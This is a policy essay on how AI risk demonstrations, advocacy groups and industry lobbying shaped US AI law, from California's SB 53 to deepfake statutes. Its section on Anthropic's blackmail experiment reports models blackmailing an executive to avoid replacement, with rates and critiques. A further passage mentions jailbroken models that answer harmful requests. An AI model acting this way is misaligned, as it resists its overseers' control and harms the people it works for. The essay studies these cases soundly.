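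Hersman and Nelson also argue that officials and companies focus their safety work too much on a lone terrorist who makes a virus, and too little on chemical weapons, explosives, organised groups and states. They do not blame Casagrande for this. Still, a demonstration has to be built around one scenario, and people who remember it may give that scenario more weight than it deserves.

### Live demonstrations for legislators

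Some groups now give demonstrations as their main work. Software engineers Lucas Hansen and Siddharth Hiregowdara founded the non-profit CivAI in 2023, and CivAI reports giving more than 100 briefings since then. Its early presentations used public information about a person, such as a LinkedIn profile, to produce fraudulent emails, fake news stories and deepfakes of that person. Pluribus News' *AI safety nonprofit demos dangers for lawmakers* describes a May 2025 demonstration for legislative staff in Sacramento. California assemblyman Josh Lowenthal lent his face and voice to the demonstration and called it a wake-up call. An election security official in Arizona, who used the same software to train county staff, thought it worked because people reacted more strongly to a deepfake of themselves.

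CivAI then moved to biological weapons. Hansen showed a reporter an app that got older models from Google and Anthropic to give what looked like detailed instructions for making dangerous pathogens. The founders took it to about two dozen private meetings in Washington with lawmakers' offices, national security officials and congressional committees, according to TIME's *The AI Safety Demo That Caused Alarm in Washington*. Hiregowdara said senior staff at one congressional office were shocked, because an AI company's lobbyists had told them two weeks earlier that safeguards prevented this.

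That reaction suggests that live demonstrations are useful because they let congressional staff, who can rarely check a company's technical assurances themselves, watch one fail. But the staff could not check whether the instructions were correct, and neither could the TIME reporter. Google said it could not verify the work without reviewing it. CivAI replied that independent biologists and virologists had found the steps "by and large correct". Anthropic's own trials had put its model below the company's threshold for danger. Both findings could be right, since mostly correct steps may still leave out the skill that a novice lacks.

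In April 2026 a Department of Homeland Security research centre gave House members a closed briefing using AI models whose built-in refusals had been disabled. Nickel (2026) reports in *House lawmakers get a chilling demo of 'jailbroken' AI* that members could question the models directly. Andrew Garbarino, chair of the Homeland Security Committee, asked one how to kidnap a member of Congress and said it answered in under three seconds. An ordinary model refused a similar request to plan an attack.

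After the demonstration, members talked about missing guardrails. But the guardrails on the models they saw had been removed after the developers built the models, so a law that only required developers to include guardrails would not have solved the problem. Legislators would have to consider who may release a model in a form that others can modify, or whether to punish the people who modify it. In Stone's terms, members saw the harm clearly but still had to choose among several causal stories.

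None of these sessions has an obvious result beyond attention. CivAI does not recommend particular policies, which makes it closer to what Signé calls a problem broker than to a policy entrepreneur. This may help it get meetings with both parties, but someone else has to propose the legislation. The Center for AI Policy took the other approach. It said in *CAIP Showcases Advanced AI Risks to Congress* that its February 2025 exhibition of live AI risks in a House office building would help motivate Congress to legislate. By the autumn of 2026, Congress had still not passed a general AI safety law. States had passed many deepfake laws by the time CivAI visited Sacramento, including 25 on elections, so its deepfake warnings reached legislators who were already active on the issue.

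Some people who work on biological risk doubt that any demonstration will be enough. Neil Sahota, a UN adviser on AI, said in *AI is making it easier for bad actors to create biosecurity threats* (Gross, 2025) that governments may not take regulation seriously until a real attack causes pain "on a massive scale". Hansen, who gives demonstrations professionally, agreed.

### Anthropic's blackmail experiment

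The best-known AI demonstration of 2025 was Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, a published experiment that placed 16 models from several companies in simulated businesses, where each could read the company's emails and send its own. In the main scenario, the model learned that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and was having an affair. The researchers had also given the model a goal that conflicted with the company's new strategy, but they had not told it to threaten anyone.

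Most of the models resorted to blackmail anyway. In 100 runs each, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did so 96% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta 80% of the time. GPT-4o did so in only 15% of runs, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick did so only after the researchers altered the prompt slightly.

The researchers then changed one condition at a time. When the models faced a threat of replacement but no conflict of goals, Claude Opus 4 still blackmailed in 86% of runs, while GPT-4.1 stopped. With neither a threat nor a conflict, no model blackmailed. An explicit instruction not to use personal affairs as leverage cut Claude's rate from 96% to 37%. These comparisons are more informative than a single alarming transcript because they show which features of the situation led to the behaviour.

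The situation was highly artificial. The researchers had repeatedly adjusted the prompts to make two Claude models more likely to misbehave. They wrote emails implying that an honest appeal would fail and that nobody else could intervene in time, so that blackmail looked like the only way to succeed. Anthropic disclosed all of this, and Fortune (2025) quoted the researchers' statement that they had "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm". The researchers knew of no case of such behaviour in real use.

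In March 2026 a member of Anthropic's alignment-science team told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the point of the work was "to have something to describe to policymakers", with results visceral enough to make the risk real to people who had never considered it (reproduced in Willison 2026). The published report had instead presented the work as an early warning and a way to find failures before they happen. The two aims are compatible, and one employee's account may not describe everyone's motives. But the remark confirms that at least part of the team had a political audience in mind, which readers of the report could not have known.

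Anthropic's blackmail experiment got wide press coverage, but its influence on law is much harder to see. California's frontier AI law of September 2025 requires developers to report certain cases in which a model deceives them to get around their controls, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it. The drafters plainly knew about such experiments. However, other researchers had published similar ones before Anthropic did, so the clause is not good evidence that this one influenced the law.

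### Experiments on legislators and the public

Case histories cannot show what officials would have done without a demonstration. Randomised experiments give better evidence of this, but the available ones tested emails, briefings and videos rather than live AI demonstrations.

The closest study is *Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting*, by Daniel Schiff, who also coded the federal AI documents, and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff. In late 2021 they worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices, nearly every one in the country. Each office received one of six messages at random. The messages contained a story, expert information, or only background on the think tank, and emphasised either technological competition or ethics. One story was about the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error. They then counted clicks on the linked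 material and on a webinar registration page, and recorded who attended the webinar.

Compared with the background message, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories raised it by 34%. That difference is too small to show that stories work better, so it is safer to conclude that the two worked equally well. The ethical messages did as well as the economic ones, and Schiff and Schiff report that this held regardless of party. This result is more hopeful for campaigners than Schiff's finding that federal documents seldom mentioned events that had harmed people.

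The percentages are relative, so if 10 in every 100 offices would have engaged anyway, a 34% rise brings that to about 13 or 14. More importantly, engagement doesn't commit a legislator to a vote or anything else, and a click may come from an aide who is briefly curious. The study measured the first step towards a law, before anyone had proposed one.

Studies of later steps disagree about whether information changes positions. For *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information* (2018), Zelizer worked with a staff member of a veterans' caucus in a Southern state legislature. The staff member met individually with about 75 legislators and briefed each on four randomly chosen bills out of 16 (Zelizer, *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise*, Niskanen Center). Legislators were 60% more likely to support a bill after a briefing on it. When the staff member criticized one bill for a drafting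 flaw, the briefing made legislators less likely to cosponsor it or vote for it.

*The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports four more experiments, which found no effect from lobbyists. In the most useful one, a legislative staff member and a disabled veteran who lobbied for veterans gave the same briefings to different legislators. The staff member's briefings raised support by about four percentage points after statistical adjustment. The veteran knew the legislature well and met 22 of the 24 legislators assigned to him, but his briefings had no measurable effect. The other three experiments used emails about higher education and asked legislators to tweet their support. In one of them, no legislators tweeted, whether or not a lobbyist had written to them, so the experiment could hardly have detected a difference.

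Camp and colleagues also summarise two experiments by other researchers. In one, calls from an interest group's staff did not win support for its bill, though calls from constituents may have helped. In the other, lobbying legislators' staff worked over dinner but not in the capitol building. One plausible explanation for all these results is that legislators give less weight to information from people who want something from them. If so, the Homeland Security centre's briefing had an advantage over any campaign group's, and CivAI has a practical reason not to recommend bills. But most of the bills in these studies were small and offered popular benefits, so the findings may not apply to disputes over AI.

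Fiction has been better tested on the public. For *The narrative of policy change*, Page, Ruebeck and Walsh (2023) recruited about 6,000 Americans who accepted that humans cause climate change but did not know that Congress had just passed a major climate law. Some watched a video about the law. Others also watched a five-minute cartoon about a woman whose dog dies in a heatwave and who then organises a march that helps bring about a climate law. A control group saw neither the video nor the cartoon.

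The factual video raised people's belief that government responds to citizens by only 0.07 standard deviations and did not make them more active. The cartoon raised that belief by a further 0.5 standard deviations. It also increased donations to lobbying groups by 19% and made people 54% more likely to look up nearby climate marches, but it had no detectable effect on whether they tried to email Congress. The participants were already worried about the climate, and the donations came out of a prize that only one of them would win. The cartoon was also a hopeful story about successful activism, unlike the horror of *Slaughterbots*. The result supports using fiction to encourage sympathisers, but does not show whether fiction can persuade a hostile committee chair.

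### Contrived tests and interested parties

Opponents of a demonstration usually say that it was contrived. Zvi's *Tales of Agentic Misalignment* quotes the pseudonymous writer Nostalgebraist, who called the approach behind the blackmail experiment "deeply, offensively unserious work". Nostalgebraist objected partly that the scenario was unrealistic, but mainly that Anthropic had not explained what real situation it stood for. Without that explanation, nobody can say how much harm the behaviour would do or how often to expect it.

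In defence of the test, *Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations* argues that the aim is to find out whether a behaviour exists and what brings it out, not how often it occurs. Anthropic had trained its models not to blackmail people in any circumstances, so one clear failure shows a gap in the training. The control runs support this argument, since models did not blackmail the executive when they had no motive. The argument rebuts the charge that the experiment showed nothing, but it would not justify telling a legislator that AI models blackmail people 96% of the time.

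To check whether the models were simply playing along with what they recognised as fiction, Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether it was in a test or in real use. It blackmailed in 55.1% of runs where it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of runs where it stated that it was in a test. This counts against the idea that the model misbehaved only because it thought it was being tested, though a model's stated reasoning may not reveal what drives its behaviour.

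Anthropic published its code, so critics could run their own versions. Nostalgebraist rewrote the scenario to make the company and its staff more believable, and was surprised to find that Claude Opus 4 still tried to resist its replacement in about half of 30 runs, although it blackmailed someone in only one. The behaviour changed greatly when Nostalgebraist altered a line instructing the model to think about its ability to keep pursuing its goals. This exchange confirmed part of the finding, identified one thing it depended on, and did more than the press coverage to establish what the experiment meant.

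Another common objection is that demonstrations by AI companies are marketing. A product that seems dangerous also seems powerful, and strict rules may favor a large company that can afford compliance more easily than its smaller rivals. The suspicion is reasonable, and the remark about policymakers will strengthen it, but a commercial motive does not make the results false. Anthropic's own model tied for the highest blackmail rate, which is an unflattering result to publish, although a company that sells itself as careful may gain from being frank. Bias is more likely to affect which experiments a company runs and publishes, and outsiders cannot correct for that by repeating the published ones. The objection also barely applies to university scientists or CivAI, who have no model to sell.

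A demonstration deserves more trust if it resembles real use, if the people who ran it disclose the set-up and have no stake in the result, and if others have repeated it. AI demonstrations so far have met these standards unevenly.

| Demonstration | How realistic were the conditions? | Can others check or repeat it? | Who presented it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Slaughterbots* | Fiction | There is no test to repeat | Campaigners for a ban |
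| Blumenthal's voice | Real software, willing subject | Yes, easily | A senator who wanted new rules |
| White House test tubes | Real chatbot, expert user, nothing assembled | No, the details are secret | Scientists |
| CivAI's biological app | Older models with safeguards bypassed | Only by experts whom CivAI chose | A non-profit with no bill to promote |
| House briefing | Real models with refusals disabled | No, the presenters concealed the models' names | A government research centre |
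| Blackmail experiment | Simulated company with other options closed off | Yes, the code is public | A company that sells one of the models |

The biological demonstrations are harder to verify than the others, because publishing the instructions for independent scientists to check would also give them to anyone who wanted to cause harm. Secrecy is the right choice, but it leaves officials relying on the word of the presenter or the company. A government laboratory could test the models in private and publish only its conclusions. The United States moved towards this after Anthropic announced its Mythos model. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation early access to their models, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*.

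## Who campaigns for and against AI rules, and how?

CivAI shows officials what AI models can do and leaves it to others to propose remedies. The policy entrepreneurs who do so mostly work for small non-profits, and are joined by a few committed legislators and sometimes Anthropic. The policy entrepreneurs who oppose them include technology investors, OpenAI's president, trade associations and members of the Trump administration.

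### What the advocates do

A campaign has to persuade people that a problem exists. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Several hundred experts signed it, including the heads of major AI companies. The statement proposed no law, but campaigners and officials could quote it later. *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the state's frontier AI bill, quotes it. ControlAI, a campaign group in London, makes a similar case to individual legislators and asks them to support binding rules in public. More than 100 British parliamentarians had done so by December 2025.

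Before the 2026 state legislative sessions, advocates were preparing model bills that legislators in different states could adapt, according to Pluribus News' *Outside groups prep AI regulation push amid tech, Trump opposition*. Two of the most active groups are Encode, which the activist Sneha Revanur founded in 2020, and the Secure AI Project. Both backed bills in Nebraska, Utah and Tennessee that would make AI companies publish safety plans. The Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* (2026) found the Nebraska and Utah bills strikingly similar but did not establish who wrote them.

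Republicans control all three legislatures, so the groups needed Republican sponsors. In Nebraska they hired lobbyists from the same law firm within days of each other in early January, and a Republican introduced the bill on 15 January. By mid-March they had spent nearly $50,000 on lobbying there. In Utah, Encode gave $10,000 to state representative Doug Fiefia's campaign days before he introduced a bill it supported. The timing could suggest that the money influenced him, but donors also give to politicians who already agree with them, and the Secure AI Project says many officials approach it first.

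Advocates campaign in the states partly because they think the federal government is moving too slowly. But Congress can preempt, or override, state laws, so some groups work in Washington mainly to prevent that. When House leaders tried to add preemption to a defence bill in late 2025, Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington advocacy group, attacked the procedure as well as the idea. Its statement, MacKenzie's *Last-Minute AI Law Preemption May Sneak into the NDAA*, pointed out that neither chamber had included preemption in its version of the bill and that nobody had published the text. That argument could appeal to members with no firm view on AI.

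Coalitions help because legislators can dismiss a single group as eccentric or self-interested. Supporters of California's bills included unions, AI researchers and startup founders. In campaigns about chatbots and children, parents are often the most persuasive members. But an ally can also make a coalition easier to attack. When the actors' union SAG-AFTRA endorsed California's first frontier AI bill, opponents could say that the bill's supporters simply wanted to slow down AI.

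Policy entrepreneurs often have to wait for another chance to pass a bill. Fiefia abandoned his under pressure from the industry and the White House. He then defeated a state senator backed by a technology-funded political network and said he would bring the proposal back, according to PYMNTS's *States Defy Washington, Tech Lobby as Voter Backlash Fuels AI Regulation*, a summary of Politico's reporting.

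The advocates' funding draws criticism. Revanur said in 2023 that Encode's main funders were the philanthropies of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, a donor to liberal causes. The Secure AI Project does not disclose its donors. Its head, Nick Beckstead, spent seven years at Open Philanthropy, a funder backed by Facebook co-founder and Democratic donor Dustin Moskovitz. The Washington Examiner presented this as a reason for conservatives to be suspicious. Encode replied that it is non-partisan and works with both parties. The Secure AI Project replied that the public overwhelmingly supports such rules. Keeping donors secret weakens the position of a group that campaigns for transparency, though knowing who they are would not show whether its bills are any good.

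### California's SB 1047 and SB 53

In 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, a bill to prevent catastrophes involving frontier models. California lets outside groups formally sponsor a bill, which usually means helping to write it and organise support. The sponsors of SB 1047 were Encode, Economic Security California Action and the political arm of the Center for AI Safety.

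OpenAI opposed the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce said it would have stifled innovation and endangered the state's position as the global centre of AI, thus presenting regulation as harmful to everyone in California, not just a few companies. Anthropic gave an amended version tentative support. The Assembly passed the bill 41–9, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

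In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered models based on their cost and computing power, regardless of how people used them. He argued that a small specialised model might be more dangerous than a large one, while the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system. But he agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" before acting. He also said that California might have to regulate alone if Congress did nothing, but that its rules must be based on evidence.

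Newsom then asked a group of experts to recommend a policy. One of its three leaders was Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had opposed SB 1047. Their report, published in June 2025, recommended more transparency, a system for reporting incidents, and independent evaluation. It compared AI with tobacco, whose manufacturers had concealed what they knew about cancer. In Stone's terms, this was a causal story in which companies hid information and disclosure was the remedy. According to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, the recommendations mostly matched the policies Newsom had vetoed, but the report barely discussed legal liability.

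Wiener rewrote SB 53, a smaller bill he had already introduced, to follow the report. When he announced the changes, he stressed that there was "no liability", according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*.

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **Who is covered** | Developers of models that used more than 10²⁶ computing operations and cost over $100 million to train | Developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations; the main duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million |
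| **Main duty** | Take safeguards before training, including a way to shut the model down, and release no model that poses an unreasonable risk | Publish a safety plan, follow it, and report serious incidents |
| **Outside audits** | Required | Not required |
| **Oversight** | A new state board with power to update the rules | Existing state agencies, which can only recommend changes to the definitions |
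| **Penalties** | Up to 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, rising to 30% | Up to $1 million |
| **Liability for harm** | Yes, in some cases | No new liability |

As the bill moved through the legislature, lawmakers weakened it further to meet opponents' concerns. They removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and limited some categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. Because of the last change, companies don't have to report some warning shots, such as a model theft that leads to no death or injury.

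Encode and Economic Security California Action sponsored the new bill too, this time with the Secure AI Project, and Anthropic supported it. Some technology companies still opposed it, but more quietly. The legislature approved it by votes of 29–8 and 45–7, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

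No AI disaster had happened in between. The Assembly committee's analysis drew its evidence of catastrophic risk mainly from experiments. It described an early version of Anthropic's blackmail test and a classroom exercise in which MIT students used chatbots to identify four potential pandemic pathogens within an hour. So demonstrations reached legislators who were about to vote on a binding law, although a citation in a staff analysis doesn't prove that anyone's vote depended on it.

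The bill and the politics had changed. The new version asked much less of companies, and Newsom would have found it awkward to reject the advice of experts he had chosen himself. *What They Are Saying*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, emphasised that the bill turned promises the largest developers had already made into law. That also made it hard for those developers to call the duties unworkable. Congress had still not acted. Because these changes happened at the same time, the case can't show which was decisive. It does show that a frontier AI law can pass without a focusing event, though whether a law as strict as SB 1047 could do so is much less certain.

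Two months after the veto of SB 1047, the policy analyst Anton Leicht argued in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (2024) that safety advocates had pushed for binding rules too early. He thought that warnings about dangers that had not yet appeared could damage their credibility, that the costs of regulation would come before any visible benefit, and that the bill had united opponents who would be better prepared next time. He would have preferred advocates to focus on building expert government bodies.

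He was right that the opposition would organise, as the spending in the 2026 elections shows. But SB 53 passed ten months after he wrote, helped considerably by the failure of SB 1047, which had led Newsom to commission the report. New York and Illinois have since adopted their own AI safety laws. A group that had waited for clearer evidence would have had no recent bill to revise.

### The campaign to override state laws

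Opponents of state regulation would rather have one federal rule, or none, than fight in 50 legislatures. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Senator Ted Cruz promoted a Senate version that tied the moratorium to federal broadband funding. Using a budget bill was clever venue shopping, because such bills need only a simple majority in the Senate.

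Governors, state attorneys general and state legislators from both parties objected. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, briefly agreed to a five-year version with exceptions, then turned against it and led the effort to remove the provision. The Senate voted 99–1 to remove it on 1 July 2025. Opposition was smaller than that margin suggests, since even Cruz voted for removal once he had clearly lost. Still, supporters had failed to find the simple majority they needed.

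They tried again that November with the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's AI adviser, and a coalition of technology companies backed the attempt. On 2 December the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, conceded that the defence bill "wasn't the best place" for the measure, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025). The Congressional Progressive Caucus (2025) had voted to oppose it. Some prominent Republicans outside Congress also opposed it, including Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida, who called the idea "a subsidy to Big Tech", StateScoop reported.

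Trump then turned to an executive order, which in December 2025 threatened to sue states that restricted AI and cut their federal funds. An executive order cannot override state law by itself, so its effect depended on whether officials carried out the threats. It discouraged some legislators at first, but by September 2026 the Justice Department had not brought the threatened lawsuits, and states were moving ahead with AI rules again.

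Supporters of preemption had offered Congress almost nothing in exchange for overriding the states, which Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* blamed for both defeats. Later proposals suggest that some legislators agreed. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would bar states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. In return, large developers would have to address and disclose catastrophic risks, as Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* explains. In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a safety group said the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

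Senate negotiators went further in September with a draft that combined preemption of state laws with a legal duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The industry's position has thus moved closer to that of carmakers in the 1960s, who accepted federal standards to escape differing state ones. State laws such as SB 53 require little, but they have given advocates something to bargain with.

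### The RAISE Act and the 2026 elections

Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly member Alex Bores, a former computer engineer, wrote the RAISE Act, a frontier AI bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025. It was stricter than California's SB 53 in some respects. Companies would have to report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days under SB 53, and the reports could include events that had not yet caused harm, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after securing changes that brought it closer to California's law.

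By then Bores was running for Congress, and the industry targeted him as a warning to other politicians. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, was founded in August 2025, the month after the moratorium failed. Super PACs are committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. The network wants light regulation and a national framework that overrides state laws. Its largest donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each.

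A rival network, Public First, supports stronger safeguards. Dario Amodei of Anthropic gave it $1 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also given millions to a non-profit associated with the network, on condition that the money not go to elections.

Both networks spent heavily on the Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Bores. Groups favouring AI safety spent $19 million to support him, according to Rogelberg's *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (2026). Bores lost to Micah Lasher on 23 June 2026, by 39% to 35% with most of the votes counted.

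The result is poor evidence that money can defeat supporters of regulation. Lasher was already the favourite, and the former New York mayor Michael Bloomberg had put $10 million behind him. The AI groups supporting Bores also outspent those opposing him by more than two to one. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, and on election night he said he would not take his cues from either company. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that such spending partly signals to other politicians that the industry will target anyone who leads on regulation without consulting it. Bores told Sledge that the attacks had "elevated" AI as an issue.

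Elsewhere the industry's record was mixed. Leading the Future won its first three races, in March, but all were for House seats that Republicans were almost certain to hold. Sledge found that only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. The largest sum spent on such a race, $4.8 million from groups linked to Leading the Future, supported Darline Graham, a Republican who lost a Senate race in South Carolina in November. In all, AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 congressional seats, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

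Political money may still affect AI law in ways that election results don't show. For example, a legislator might quietly drop a bill to avoid becoming a target. Voters may not punish such caution. In a March 2026 poll, 57% of voters thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, but another survey ranked AI only 29th in importance among 39 issues.

### How AI becomes a partisan issue

Concern about AI is more bipartisan than concern about most subjects in American politics. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff investigated why, and whether this would last. In December 2021 they sent a survey to 7,355 state legislators, and 129 from 44 states answered. They also studied AI laws that three states passed between 2019 and 2022.

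In the survey, 65% said it was better to start regulating AI than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. Similar shares of Democrats and Republicans considered AI's social and ethical risks a major concern, but Democrats were more likely to prefer formal regulation (67%, compared with 38% of Republicans). The parties also disagreed when AI involved issues they already disputed. For example, half of Democrats thought the risks of police use of AI outweighed the benefits, compared with 18% of Republicans.

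The four case studies follow the same pattern.

| Case | What legislators debated | How they voted |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2019: software that predicts whether defendants are safe to release before trial | Sponsors dropped a demand that the software be free of bias and kept public access to how it works | Unanimous |
| Illinois, 2019 and 2021: AI in hiring | The first law required notice and consent; an amendment added reports on applicants' race | Bipartisan, then some Republicans opposed |
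| Colorado, 2021: AI in insurance pricing | Racial discrimination, with insurers on one side and civil rights groups on the other | Along party lines |
| Colorado, 2022: facial recognition by police and schools | Accuracy and bias, with six academics in favour and little organised opposition | Some Republicans in favour |

Jacobson and colleagues identify four things that can trigger a partisan fight: how people define the problem, which policy tool they propose, who takes part, and which existing policy area they attach the issue to. Advocates can control some of these. In Colorado, the facial recognition bill covered schools as well as the police, which made it less of a standard argument about crime. Jacobson and colleagues call this "subsystem shopping", which means attaching an issue to a more favorable policy area. It differs from venue shopping, in which advocates look for a more favorable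 institution.

The Idaho case also had an unusual policy entrepreneur, the head of a trade association for bail insurers. He helped draft the bill because software that led courts to release more defendants without bail threatened his members' business. Republicans who would normally have listened to business objections to regulation instead heard a business argument for it.

The evidence is limited because only about 2% of the legislators answered, Republicans were over-represented, and no respondents came from California or Texas. The case studies cover only laws that passed, so they cannot show how often partisanship stops a bill from passing. All of the evidence predates ChatGPT's rise and the industry's large political spending. But the findings help explain why advocates took a bill about publishing safety plans to Utah and Nebraska. Transparency was the remedy that both parties most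 readily accepted. Jacobson and colleagues warn that such agreement can be shallow, since Democrats may see a disclosure law as a first step toward stronger rules, while Republicans see it as a way to avoid them.

### Who is trying to capture the regulator?

Each side accuses the other of "regulatory capture", in which an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. In the classic theory, which the economist George Stigler set out in 1971, established companies welcome overly strict rules because new competitors can't afford to comply. In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of this, saying it was using fear to bring about regulation that hurt startups.

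*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines capture more broadly, as policy that harms the public interest and that industry influence helped to produce. A good law that companies lobbied for is therefore not capture. Under this definition, companies can capture policy by weakening a rule or preventing it altogether.

In one interview study, 17 experts from universities, government and civil society discussed how AI companies influence American policy. Fifteen described agenda-setting, in which companies steer debate towards some problems and away from others. Thirteen mentioned lobbying and similar advocacy, ten mentioned influence over academic research, and nine mentioned the selective release of information. The experts worried more about weak or absent regulation than about rules that keep out competitors. Nobody in the sample spoke for the industry,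 and the interviews record the experts' beliefs rather than measure how much any of these methods changed a law.

In response to Sacks's accusation, Anthropic says the laws it supports would not burden startups because they apply mainly to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. This is a good reply for SB 53, because smaller companies that train frontier models have only light duties under it, and most startups never train one. Non-profits such as Encode can also say that they have no AI products to protect, although PYMNTS notes that some advocacy groups receive money connected to Anthropic.

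SB 53 lost its audits and most of its penalties after industry objections, and Anthropic supported the result. Whether this looks like regulatory capture or ordinary compromise depends on whether one thinks those provisions were necessary or premature. The definition of capture can't settle the question, because the two sides disagree about what the public interest requires.

Companies will also keep some influence because they know more about their models than officials do. Wei and colleagues therefore recommend that governments build their own technical expertise and that researchers have funding independent of the industry.

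## Why did sexual deepfakes and harm to children bring laws first?

California needed two attempts to pass even a light law on frontier models, and Congress has passed none. Legislators have moved faster against fake sexual images of real people and chatbots that become the confidants of troubled teenagers. Widespread sympathy for the victims, the usual explanation, accounts for the attention these harms received but not for which bills passed. Several bills to protect the same groups of victims failed, and Tennessee passed one of the earliest AI laws even though there was no comparable victim.

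### Two high schools and a pop star

The word "deepfake" comes from a Reddit user who in late 2017 posted pornographic videos with actresses' faces placed on other women's bodies. In 2019, Virginia extended its law against sharing sexual images without consent to cover fakes. Most states still had no similar law by October 2023, when cases arose at two high schools.

In Aledo, Texas, a classmate used AI to turn ordinary photographs of 14-year-old Elliston Berry and several friends into nude images and shared them on Snapchat. In Westfield, New Jersey, Francesca Mani, also 14, learned that boys at her school had made fake nudes of her and other girls. Both mothers felt that the schools had done too little and went to legislators. Berry's family says the images stayed on Snapchat for about nine months, until Senator Ted Cruz's office contacted the company.

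In January 2024, fake sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift spread on X. One post drew more than 45 million views before X suspended the account. X then blocked searches for her name for a few days, and the White House called for legislation. The incident fit Birkland's definition of a focusing event more closely than the school cases did, because it was sudden and officials learned of it at the same time as the public.

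Within a week, senators from both parties introduced the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims sue people who make or share sexual deepfakes. A 2022 federal law already let people sue over real intimate images, so the drafters had a model. The Senate passed the bill without objection that July, but the House never voted on it.

The law that Congress did pass grew out of Berry's case. Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar introduced the TAKE IT DOWN Act in June 2024. The Senate passed it in December, and congressional leaders put it into a year-end spending package, which collapsed after Donald Trump and Elon Musk attacked it for other reasons. The sponsors reintroduced the bill in January 2025. The Senate passed it unanimously on 13 February, according to Privacy Daily's *House Passes Take It Down Act on Near-Unanimous Vote Despite Privacy Concerns* (2025). The House passed it 409–2 in late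 April, and Deseret News' *Congress bans revenge porn* (2025) reports that both opponents were Republicans. Trump signed it on 19 May.

The politics had changed since December, though the bill's text and the evidence mostly had not. Republicans now controlled both chambers, Cruz chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, and Melania Trump had taken up the bill and invited Berry and Mani to a public meeting at the Capitol. The bill had nearly passed without the First Lady, so she probably did more to speed its passage than to save it.

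The Act's two main parts are new criminal prohibitions and new duties for platforms, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act*. Anyone who knowingly publishes an intimate image, real or AI-made, without the subject's consent can face up to two years in prison, or three if the subject is a child. Websites and apps that host users' posts must remove such an image and any identical copies within 48 hours of a valid request.

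Both parts of the bill had precedents. Nearly every state already punished the sharing of real intimate images, and copyright owners had been sending removal notices to websites under a 1998 law. Companies including Meta and Snap supported the bill, which required little change from them because they already removed such images under their own rules. It also put no duty on the companies whose software generates the fake ones.

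### Grok undresses people on request

That omission mattered within months, when X users found in late December 2025 that Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company xAI, would edit a photograph of a real person to remove most of their clothes and post the result publicly. The research group AI Forensics studied 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from the last week of the year, Computer Weekly reports. It found that 53% of the images showed people in "minimal attire", and that 81% of these people appeared to be women.

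The number of images that showed children is less certain. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites a figure of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse from a campaign group, the Center for Countering Digital Hate. Australia's online safety regulator said in January that the examples involving children it had reviewed did not meet the country's legal threshold for child sexual abuse material. Both could be right, because a disturbing, sexualised picture of a child is not necessarily illegal in every country.

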